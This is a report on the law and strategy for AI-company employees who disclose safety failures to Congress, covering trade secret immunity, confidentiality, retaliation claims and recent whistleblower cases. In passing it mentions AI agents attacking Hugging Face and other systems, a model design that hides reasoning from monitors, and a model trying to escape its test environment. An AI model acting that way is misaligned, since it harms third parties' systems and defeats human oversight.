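First, the employee can speak from memory. Memorized information can still be a trade secret, so this does not defeat a trade secret claim. But she will not have taken any property, broken a promise to return documents or left a record of unusual downloads. Her account will be less persuasive without a document, but she can give the committee the report's title and date and the name of the team that holds it. The committee can then request the report or subpoena it.

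Second, she should use only systems she has permission to use, because the DTSA immunity does not excuse unlawful access to a computer. The Ohio judge dismissed the claim against Pircio under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, because he had misused access he already had. Three months later, the Supreme Court read the law similarly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A researcher who opens a report available to her whole team is in a much better position than one who borrows a colleague's password. She should not log in after leaving the company, even if her account still works.

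Third, she can summarise. A senator can learn what matters from "The model failed the company's own test, and the filter did not block the answers." Sharing the thousands of test questions and answers behind that sentence would give the company a stronger claim and would probably not change the senator's mind.

### Details that could help an attacker

Some information is dangerous to share regardless of who owns it, such as the steps for making a pathogen, working code for a cyberattack, or prompts that reliably defeat a safeguard. A worker should leave these details out of emails and ordinary meetings, say only that they exist, and let the committee arrange a secure way to receive them.

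Export rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, and some congressional aides and fellows may be foreign nationals. The DTSA immunity does not excuse a violation of export law or the disclosure of classified information. If a file is marked as export-controlled or came from government work, an employee should ask a lawyer experienced with these rules before describing its contents to anyone else.

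### A three-page memo on a failed safety test

Suppose the pathogen engineer works in California for a large developer. Under its published framework, an outside panel will review any model that fails a named biological test. The new model failed it, managers cancelled the review, and release is three weeks away. She drafts a memo to a senator whose committee is looking into AI safety. The first page describes these events, the second gives technical evidence, and the third argues for a licensing law.

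| Content of the draft | Main risk | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| The failed test, cancelled review and release date | A contract claim; a weak trade secret claim | Keep, and cite the framework and SB 53 |
| Full table of scores | May reveal how well rival safeguards work | Say that the model failed, and by roughly how much |
| The model's answers about the pathogen | Could help an attacker | Remove, and offer to discuss secure delivery |
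| Her theory that a new training method caused the failure | Reveals a valuable trade secret | Remove |
| The test report, attached | Claims over property and documents | Give its title, date and location |
| The case for a licensing law | Suggests a second purpose | Put it in a separate letter |

The revised memo fits on one page. It should begin by saying that she is writing in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of SB 53. The first item should be the cancelled review, which has already happened, rather than the planned release. She should write the memo on her own computer, show it to her lawyer first, and let the lawyer deliver it to the senator. The lawyer should record exactly what they send and to whom, so they can answer the company as quickly as Pircio's lawyer did.

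If the framework had not included a commitment to a review, she would probably have no violation to report and could not count on the immunity. The same page would still be reasonably safe from a trade secret claim, because a competitor would learn almost nothing useful from it. The longer draft would not be reasonably safe, and the training method on its second page would be the hardest part to defend.

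## Arranging and giving the briefing

The engineer who found the pathogen problem has a one-page memo, and the model's release is three weeks away. The order of her next steps affects which laws protect her, who learns her name and whether Congress hears about the problem in time.

### Before contacting Congress

An employee should start by hiring her own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. The Signals Network suggests a lawyer who knows which legislators care about the subject, sit on the relevant committees and have treated earlier sources well. The lawyer can also sound out a legislator's office without naming her.

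The employee then has to decide whether to tell someone inside the company first. New York's Labor Law 740 usually requires an employee to tell a supervisor before she volunteers information to a legislator. SOX and the federal contractor laws do not require this, though both also protect reports to certain people inside the company.

An internal report may lead the company to fix the problem, and it creates evidence that managers knew about it. But managers also learn from it which employee is worried. If a senator asks about the same test a week later, they will probably guess where the question came from, and they may already have cut off her access to the results. With release so close, she might give them a few days to answer the report, but not a month.

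Reporting to an agency first makes sense when a law gives more protection to employees who do. Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. California's SB 53 more clearly protects a report to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre than a briefing to a senator. An employee doesn't have to wait for the agency to finish before taking the same information to Congress, and legislators can press the agency to act.

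### Choosing a recipient

Several statutes protect a briefing only if the audience is one the statute lists, so an employee should check the wording of the law she relies on before she chooses which office to brief.

| Recipient | What it can do | Privacy | Who the laws name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's personal office | Write letters and request documents | Few people need to know | SOX and the contractor laws name members but not their personal aides |
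| Committee staff working for the majority | Ask the chair for a hearing or subpoena | In the House, every member may see the committee's official records | SOX names committees; the contractor laws name committee representatives |
| Committee staff working for the minority | Write letters and prepare hearing questions | Can often work without telling the majority at first | Same as for majority staff |
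| Intelligence committee | Investigate secret programmes and issue subpoenas | Cleared staff and secure rooms | The 1998 intelligence whistleblower law names these committees |
| State legislature or city council | Hold hearings and often issue subpoenas | Some state records laws cover legislators' emails | New York's section 740 names their members and employees; SOX and the contractor laws do not |

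The Lloyd-La Follette Act leaves a federal scientist freer to choose.

The Senate Commerce Committee is an obvious choice for the engineer. Its chair, Ted Cruz, oversees the department that runs the AI testing centre, and he said on television in September 2026 that he was working on a bill about AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

Party control complicates the choice. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that most of the members of Congress calling for urgent action on AI that month were Democrats, while Republicans controlled both chambers and therefore the committees. The offices most eager to hear from an AI worker may be unable to compel her company to answer. Briefing staff from both parties would make it harder for the company to call her partisan, but more people would know who she is. Committee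 chairs can also change in January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

An intelligence committee is the right place for classified material, but a commercial model's test results have little to do with the committee's work and could go unread there.

### What the Whistleblower Ombuds does

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains and advises the staff of House offices, who can call it when someone like the engineer gets in touch. It can't take her report itself. The four-person office held 258 consultations on individual cases in 2025, about five a week (Devine, Jones and colleagues, *2025 Annual Report*). The Senate had no equivalent when The Signals Network wrote its guide in 2022.

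Staff from 57% of House offices took at least one of its courses in 2025. The aide who answers the phone may well have had no training, so callers may want to ask whether the office has a designated whistleblower liaison, as 44% do.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures* sets out how an office should treat a source. Before taking any details, the aide should warn her about retaliation, suggest that she see a lawyer and tell her not to use her work phone or email. The aide should also decline documents at this stage. Offices can ignore the template, but the engineer's lawyer can use it to propose terms:

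- The office will say which of its staff will know her name.
- It will ask her before it gives another office, an agency or the company anything that could identify her.
- Her lawyer will see any letter or press release based on her information before it goes out.
- The office will say when she should expect an answer, even if the answer is no.
- Everyone will use an agreed secure channel. The House has allowed staff to use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, since early 2025.

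She should get these terms in writing. A court probably wouldn't enforce them against a legislator, but they would help show that she spoke in confidence, which matters for her trade secret immunity.

### How well Congress can keep a name private

Clause 21 of the House's code of conduct forbids members and staff to reveal some whistleblowers' identities (U.S. House of Representatives, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). A member or aide who breaks this rule can face a fine, a reprimand or expulsion, according to the National Whistleblower Center.

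However, the rule has gaps that matter to AI staff. It covers only people who report wrongdoing under the WPA or another federal law that gives them a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. An engineer who relies only on New York law may not be covered. An aide may not realise this, since the main text of the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* tells staff to inform whistleblowers of "their right to confidentiality" without mentioning the limit. The rule also forbids only "knowingly and willfully" revealing a name in public, so it doesn't cover a careless remark or, as written, a private call to the company.

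There are exceptions. An office may name a source who has agreed in writing or has already gone public. A committee chair may also name a source if two-thirds of the committee vote that doing so is in the public interest. The committee should warn the source beforehand if possible, but the source cannot block the decision. The House adopts its rules anew every two years, so anyone planning a briefing for 2027 should check that the clause is still there.

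The Signals Network found no similar rule in the Senate. Senate rules do punish members and staff for revealing a committee's confidential business, but those rules may not cover an informal chat with a senator's aide.

Even a careful office can expose a source by accident. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) warns that sources often know something so specific that their "facts are their signature". If only six people saw the pathogen results, a letter that quotes the failure rate could be enough to identify her. The office could instead ask the company for every biological test report from the past year. Her memo can still give the report's exact title and date, so that staff will notice if it is missing.

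An employee could stay anonymous even to the legislator's office, but staff may ignore a tip they cannot check. It usually works better if a few staff know her name and keep it from the company. However, if the company never learns that she briefed anyone, she will find it hard to claim later that it punished her for the briefing.

A closed session offers more privacy than a public hearing. A House committee must vote before it releases closed-session testimony, but it can later do so against the witness's wishes. The company may also notice her absence from work or hear about the session from someone who attended.

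### The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect the source

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents anyone outside Congress from holding its members legally liable for what they say in either chamber. *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) explains that courts apply this protection to all "legislative acts", including those of aides. The company can still sue the engineer for writing the memo, even though nobody can sue a senator for reading it aloud in a committee hearing.

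Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm, was in this position in the 1990s. He had copied confidential papers belonging to the firm's client, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The firm sued him in 1993, and a court ordered him to hand over whatever he still had and not to disclose anything he had learned at work.

The next year, copies of the company's papers reached a House subcommittee that was investigating nicotine. Its chair, Henry Waxman, said on the radio that someone had "evidently" stolen them. Brown & Williamson subpoenaed Waxman and another member, Ron Wyden, to get the papers. The D.C. Circuit sided with the congressmen in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams* (1995), because Congress may keep and use material even if somebody broke the law to obtain it. The decision did not lift the order against Williams.

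The Speech or Debate Clause may not keep a source's identity secret. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), a grand jury wanted to know how Senator Mike Gravel had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that the grand jury could ask his aide where the papers came from, as long as the questions did not touch on a legislative act. The clause also doesn't prevent a company's lawyers in a lawsuit from questioning an employee under oath about what she told Congress.

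Appeals courts disagree about whether investigators can see legislative documents in a legislator's files. The D.C. Circuit has held that investigators may not force a member to disclose them. The Ninth Circuit lets investigators in criminal cases read them but not use them as evidence against the member. An engineer's emails to her representative could therefore reach prosecutors, though this would be unusual.

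The protection covers only legislative acts. Courts treat press releases and help for constituents as political work, so a company could sue a member who put its secrets in a newsletter. Careful offices may therefore hesitate to publicise a disclosure, even when they believe it.

### What Congress can promise

Congress cannot legally protect a source from a lawsuit, according to The Signals Network. The group quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told Frances Haugen in October 2021, after she had disclosed internal Facebook documents, that senators would do "anything and everything to protect and stop any retaliation", though he could not guarantee that protection.

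A friendly office can still ask the company for a briefing, demand documents, publicly support the source or introduce a bill. It can also warn her employer in writing not to retaliate, although the letter would reveal that she is a source. If she would rather testify under legal compulsion, a committee can subpoena her. If two-thirds of its members agree, the committee can also ask a court to bar prosecutors from using her compelled testimony against her. A court order of this kind would not stop her employer from firing or suing her.

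Clause 20 of the House code of conduct forbids members and employees of the House from retaliating against people who give truthful information to certain House offices or to law enforcement. It doesn't bind AI companies, so it doesn't stop them from retaliating against their employees. The National Whistleblower Center summarises the clause as covering information given to Congress generally, but the only House offices it names are bodies such as the Committee on Ethics.

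### The meeting and the record

The first meeting should be short. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends a brief summary, a timeline and a clear request, with emphasis on the consequences for the public. The engineer might ask the senator to write to the company before the release date and find out why it cancelled the outside review. That is more likely to produce a result in three weeks than a request to "look into AI safety".

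Staff will probably ask how she got her information, whether any law or contract restricts sharing it, whom else she has told and whether colleagues can confirm it. She should prepare answers with her lawyer. Naming colleagues could expose them to retaliation they never agreed to risk, so she can instead say that other people saw the results and offer to ask them whether they would talk.

She should attend on her own time and leave her work laptop at home. In the meeting, she should separate what she saw from what she heard or inferred. This makes her more credible and reduces her legal risk, since a wilful lie to committee staff can be a crime. If she finds a mistake afterwards, her lawyer should correct it in writing.

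Her lawyer should keep a dated note of who attended, what she disclosed and what the staff agreed to do. A short email to the office confirming the terms is also useful. If she uses Signal, she and her lawyer should decide at the start whether to set messages to delete automatically. Automatic deletion protects her if someone takes her phone, but it destroys her evidence, and deleting messages to keep them from an official inquiry can be a crime.

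### Crimes against congressional witnesses

Federal criminal law protects congressional witnesses in three main ways.

- Under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, it is a crime to obstruct an inquiry by either House or a committee, whether corruptly or by threats. The usual maximum is five years in prison. If the engineer has spoken only to a member's personal office, there may be no inquiry to obstruct.
- Under § 1512, it is a crime to threaten people, or corruptly persuade them, in order to influence or prevent testimony in an official proceeding, which includes a proceeding before Congress. The maximum for this is 20 years. The proceeding need not have started yet, although prosecutors would have to show that the offender had one in mind.
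- Under § 1513, it is a crime to injure people or damage their property because they testified. The same section also makes it a crime to interfere with someone's job in retaliation, but only if that person gave truthful information about a possible federal offence to a law enforcement officer.

A manager who threatens to fire an engineer if she testifies to Congress may well be committing a crime. Firing her afterwards without having threatened her may not be a crime, unless she had also reported a federal offence to someone like an FBI agent. Whether the firing is illegal will usually depend on an employment statute such as SOX, so the template's suggestion that offices write to employers "that it is illegal to retaliate against a congressional witness" is too broad.

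Only prosecutors can bring charges under these laws, and a conviction would not by itself get the engineer her job back. It's also unclear when a company that enforces a contract against a witness is obstructing Congress. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into Meta's pursuit of Sarah Wynn-Williams may test that question.

### Former insiders at the Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal held a public hearing with four former insiders: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

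Saunders made the most specific disclosure. He testified that OpenAI had gone for long periods with security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This gave senators a concrete problem to ask the company about, and he didn't have to explain how to exploit the weaknesses. Toner mostly described attitudes, saying that people inside the companies took the prospect of human-level AI much more seriously than the public did. She also recommended better protection for whistleblowers.

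In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican at the hearing, co-sponsored it. The hearing may have helped, but Grassley was already interested. He had written to OpenAI about its staff agreements the month before the hearing. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. Congress has passed neither bill.

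### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, went to the public first. He gave up his equity when he left. On 8 September 2026 he warned on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development, which he and Representative Greg Casar introduced later that month. Congressional leaders showed much less urgency. The House had only four session days left before the November elections, and its Speaker gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill.

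Coxon's influence is easy to exaggerate. Legislators already had other reasons to worry when he spoke, because AI agents had broken into outside systems in several incidents. John Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on a safety bill "for quite a while", although The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar together on it.

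Some legislators were unimpressed. One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat still supported a select committee, partly so that other staff wouldn't have to learn about AI.

The New York City Council moved faster than Congress. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after her office warned that it might subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit stayed away despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to take it to court, which suggests that a determined company can resist even a subpoena for some time.

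Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon appeared voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed an NDA, but a city's power to compel testimony normally ends at the state border. A witness in California who answers a New York subpoena by video might struggle to show that he had no choice.

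The witnesses' statements differed a good deal in how much a legislator could check:

- Coxon said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. This is a prediction, and under the *Chambers* factors a court might well call the danger speculative. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. A committee could test that by asking for review records.
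- Kokotajlo said OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The delay is a fact that investigators can verify, but he had left the company two years earlier and was not a first-hand witness.
- Turner said he had sent DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures while trying to stop a deal with the Pentagon. By his account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He had first-hand knowledge and could point to a document, though he had already told the story in a public essay.

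The council was considering ten AI bills, including one of Menin's that would give whistleblowers part of any fine a company paid for a violation they had reported.

Coxon reached far more legislators in a week than the Senate witnesses had in 2024, with less specific information. His approach would be risky for the engineer to copy, because she could still be fired, while Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic. The private-sector laws that protect briefings to Congress do not list readers of X as a permitted audience. She could also lose the trade secret immunity by posting publicly.

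Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin invited current employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Section 740 would protect an engineer who works in New York if she accepted. If she works in California, SB 53 would not cover a private call to the same council, and she would do better to take her memo to Washington.

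## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

The pathogen engineer takes her memo to a Senate committee. Three weeks later her company dismisses her, citing only a reorganisation of her team. Even if a statute protects her briefing, she has to prove that it helped cause the dismissal, and most of the evidence is in the company's files.

### What each side has to prove

SOX, the WPA, the contractor laws and California's two laws divide the burden of proof in much the same way. The worker must first show that each of four things is more likely than not.

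1. She made a protected disclosure, based on a reasonable belief.
2. Her employer knew about it. The Labor Department's rules for SOX complaints also accept a suspicion, which helps a worker whose name the committee kept private.
3. The employer harmed her at work. Dismissal is the clearest case, but SOX also lists demotion, suspension, threats and harassment.
4. The disclosure was a contributing factor in that harm. It need not have been the main reason.

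Managers rarely put in writing that they are firing someone for talking to a legislator, so workers usually prove the fourth point with indirect evidence. It helps if the firing came soon after the briefing, or if the worker received a good performance review shortly before the briefing and a bad one shortly after. It also helps if the company skipped its usual procedure or changed its explanation for the firing.

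If the worker succeeds, the employer can still win by showing, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. This means that the employer's account must be highly probable. A good reason for firing her is not enough if the company would not have acted on it. In WPA cases, judges look at how strong the employer's reason was, how much motive its officials had to retaliate, and how it treated similar employees who had disclosed nothing. The engineer's lawyer would therefore ask who else lost a job in the reorganisation.

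New York's section 740 does not set out this two-stage test. Under it, the employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and courts have generally required stronger proof of causation from the worker.

### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required his reports to be independent. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite a recent strong review. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint.

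A jury found for Murray under SOX, but a federal appeals court set aside the verdict because he had not been required to prove "retaliatory intent", roughly meaning hostility toward him for speaking up. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in February 2024. The official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) gives two main reasons. SOX does not mention such intent, and Congress had already chosen a way to find out why an employer acted, which was to make the employer explain itself once the worker had shown a contributing factor.

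The engineer therefore does not need evidence that her manager was hostile, such as an angry email. Firing her only because the briefing upset an important customer is still retaliation, even if her manager liked her.

Holland & Knight's *No Retaliatory Intent Required?* (2024), a law firm's note, told employers that the decision was "nothing new". That is largely true for California, because the Ninth Circuit had already taken this view. Workers must still show that the employer treated them worse because of the disclosure, as both the note and a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito point out.

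Murray then lost his verdict a second time. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held 2–1 that this was too broad, because a disclosure must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. The disclosure affected how the company handled the dismissal, but it may have played no part in the decision.

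The example is sensible, but the judge's wording is unlikely to have misled many jurors. During deliberations, they asked whether "UBS" included people who contributed to the decision passively, by not fighting for Murray, which suggests they were thinking about what had really happened to him.

According to Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts accept the wording that the Second Circuit rejected. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records. For now, an AI worker who sues under SOX faces a stricter test in New York than in San Francisco.

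The Second Circuit accepted that the WPA is more generous. A civil servant can prove a contributing factor just by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. The contractor laws adopt the WPA's burdens of proof, so an engineer at a Pentagon supplier can prove it the same way. If both SOX and a contractor law cover her, this is a good reason to file under the contractor law too.

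Murray's case also shows how long a remedy can take. The second ruling took away his $903,300 award and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In February 2026 a judge ordered a full retrial, and the case settled the following month (Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) dates his first lawsuit to 2012, 14 years before the settlement.

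### Where to file, and how soon

The table sets out the five main federal routes. The nuclear law is section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and the aviation law is known as AIR21. Neither covers ordinary AI companies, but both could be models for a law that does.

| Law | Where to file | Deadline | When the case may move to court | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA | Office of Special Counsel | Three years | The worker may go to the Merit Systems Protection Board after 120 days, or once the office closes her case, and from there to a federal appeals court | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |
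| Contractor laws | Inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract or grant | Three years | After the agency refuses relief, or after 210 days without a decision (longer if she agrees to an extension); jury trial available | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |
| SOX | Labor Department | 180 days | After 180 days without a final decision; jury trial available | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages, legal fees |
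| Nuclear law | Labor Department | 180 days | After one year without a final decision | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |
| Aviation law | Labor Department | 90 days | No move to a trial court; either side may take the final order to a federal appeals court | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |

The filing period usually starts when the worker learns of the decision, which may be weeks before her last day. Asking the company to reconsider does not normally stop it. Someone who learned on 1 October 2026 that she had lost her job would have until the end of October to file a general workplace safety complaint under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, until 30 December to file under the aviation law, and until 30 March 2027 to file under SOX.

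State deadlines can be longer. New York gives a worker two years to sue under section 740, and she can seek a jury trial and punitive damages. California generally allows three years for a claim under section 1102.5. In both states she can go straight to court.

Reinstatement matters most to someone who wants to keep working on the problem she reported, though many workers would rather take money and leave. Under SOX, the nuclear law and the aviation law, the Labor Department can order reinstatement before the case is over, but courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce an interim order under SOX. By the time a final order arrives, the model she was worried about may be several generations old.

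### How often workers win

Workers rarely win a formal decision. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of SOX complaints and found that 3.6% of workers won at the Labor Department's first stage. On appeal to the department's judges, 6.5% won. Those figures are old, and the department has since relaxed some of the rules that defeated early complaints. But many of those workers lost on legal questions, such as whether the law covered them, and an AI worker relying on a law written for another industry faces the same risk.

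Despite the low success rate, some workers recover something by settling. In the Labor Department's statistics, settlements far outnumber formal findings for the worker, and the Office of Special Counsel also obtains most of its results for federal employees by negotiating with their agencies. The totals do not show which settlements were good results and which were small payments to people who had run out of money.

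Before signing a settlement, the engineer should check that it leaves her free to speak to Congress again. The Labor Department reviews settlements of complaints pending before it, and its policy is to reject terms that restrict reports to the government. If she settles privately before filing a complaint, nobody else might review the terms.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni specialised in whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

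Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the investigation. OpenAI suspected a leak after a September article described a new OpenAI model whose design made its reasoning less visible to people. Its security team called the researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Constantin adds that Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a safety research group, and that OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in the chats.

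After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said publicly that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not identify the information or the policies (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

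The researchers deny leaking. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, write that they were not the source for the September article, which had undermined their own work. They then answer for each person separately:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
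- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove the access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni accepts that he shared material outside the company, but he and OpenAI dispute whether it was still sensitive and whether he had permission. If the chats have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what they contained. Press reports also differed on who received the material. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described the recipient as a "third-party AI safety organization", while later reports named Greenblatt. A court may treat an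 employer's changing explanations as a sign that it is hiding the real one, but these differences come from press reports, and OpenAI's own statements have been consistent, if vague.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

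No reply or lawsuit by the researchers had become public by early December. The Democrats were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena. OpenAI had answered Casar's August letter about the breach, but he called that answer "insufficient" because it did not include the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The researchers may have years to sue, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence about the strength of their case.

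If California law governs their employment, as seems likely, OpenAI could dismiss them without a good reason unless a statute prohibited it. Their talks with outsiders are probably unprotected, so their best claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5 may rest on what they said inside the company. The *Journal* described the three as campaigning internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny. They would need to identify particular warnings they gave about a catastrophic risk or a violation of law, and show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal.

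### The same conversation with a committee

Several laws would apply differently if an OpenAI researcher had told a congressional committee's staff, rather than an outside expert, that a new design would stop the company from noticing when a model tried to escape its test environment.

- The contractor laws protect a report to committee staff but not one to an outside expert. The researcher would still have to show a substantial and specific danger, and the Hugging Face breach would help. OpenAI's Pentagon work may make it a covered employer.
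- SOX names Congress but not outside experts, and would help only if the researcher reported fraud at a covered company. It also protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. Someone in Korbak's position could argue that this included METR, though a court might well say that an independent investigator does not work for the company.
- California's section 1102.5 could protect a report of a violation to a committee inquiry, and SB 53 might protect a warning to Congress. Neither law covers a chat with an outside expert.
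- New York's section 740 would protect the committee conversation if the researcher worked there and met its rule on telling a supervisor first. A private research group is not one of its public bodies.
- The trade secret immunity could cover a confidential report of a suspected violation to a legislator, but not to an outside expert who is neither an official nor a lawyer.

The WPA is the exception, because it generally protects a federal scientist's unclassified warning to either audience.

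Even if the conversation was protected, the researcher would still have to prove retaliation. If security staff found messages to the committee on his phone in September and OpenAI fired him on 1 October, he could easily show that the company knew about the briefing, and the timing would support his claim that it contributed to the firing. OpenAI would reply that it would have fired anyone who used disappearing messages to discuss unreleased models with outsiders.

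To test that, the researcher would ask how the company had treated staff who did the same for reasons unrelated to safety, perhaps while looking for another job. OpenAI might point to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. But he had also worked on safety, so he is not a very useful comparison. OpenAI could also say that it had unusual reasons to worry about leaks in September. Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room.

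The researcher would have a much weaker case if he had sent the same details to both the committee and the outside expert. OpenAI could then say that it fired him for telling the expert, which no statute protected, and would have fired him even if he had never spoken to Congress. A worker who plans a briefing should keep it separate from her ordinary contacts with safety groups.

California's Labor Code section 980 generally bars employers from demanding access to workers' personal messages, but it lets them ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. An employee may refuse, but the company may then dismiss her for not cooperating. She would then need to show that the investigation was itself a response to a protected disclosure.

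### Harms that most laws miss

A company can retaliate against a whistleblower without firing her, for instance by investigating her. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that whistleblower statutes, except the one covering the armed forces, generally do not forbid this. A federal civilian employee can challenge a retaliatory investigation only if it leads to a punishment that the WPA prohibits. An AI worker might spend months under suspicion, without access to her projects, and then learn that the company had found nothing. Employees of listed companies might be able to argue that such an investigation violated SOX's ban on harassment, but they would have to show that it went beyond an ordinary inquiry.

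Anti-retaliation laws also leave a gap when the employer takes legal action against the worker, as Meta did in its arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams. A law that gives a worker her job back does not usually cover the cost of her defence when the company sues her over a contract. It is also hard to argue that a claim with some legal basis is retaliation, even if the company would never have brought it against an employee who had not spoken out.

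Equity can be worth more than salary at an AI company. If a dismissal was unlawful, a court that has to make the worker whole can count shares that would have vested later, but it must also decide what they were worth. That is fairly easy for a listed company and much harder for a private one, whose staff may be able to sell only when the company allows it. A worker who resigns because her colleagues have frozen her out may lose the same shares, and to recover their value she would first have to prove that the company had made her job intolerable. In the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and asked whether it followed the same rules itself, though such a policy may not mention equity.

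Immigration rules add to the pressure. A researcher on an H-1B, a common work visa, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. Even the quickest route in the table takes longer than that.

A federal contractor's employee may need a security clearance to do her job. According to a guide from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a whistleblower can challenge a retaliatory suspension of her clearance only if it lasts at least a year, and by then she may have had to find other work. The guide also lists doxing, the publication of someone's personal details, among the harms that whistleblower laws generally don't cover. It can be hard to prove who did it, especially if it was a stranger rather than a manager.

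The statutes also give outside organisations little protection. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. If a company cut off an auditor because its staff had spoken to Congress, the auditor would usually have no retaliation claim, since it was never an employee. It might have a contract claim, but only if the company had promised continued access.

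## Nuclear and aviation laws as models for AI staff

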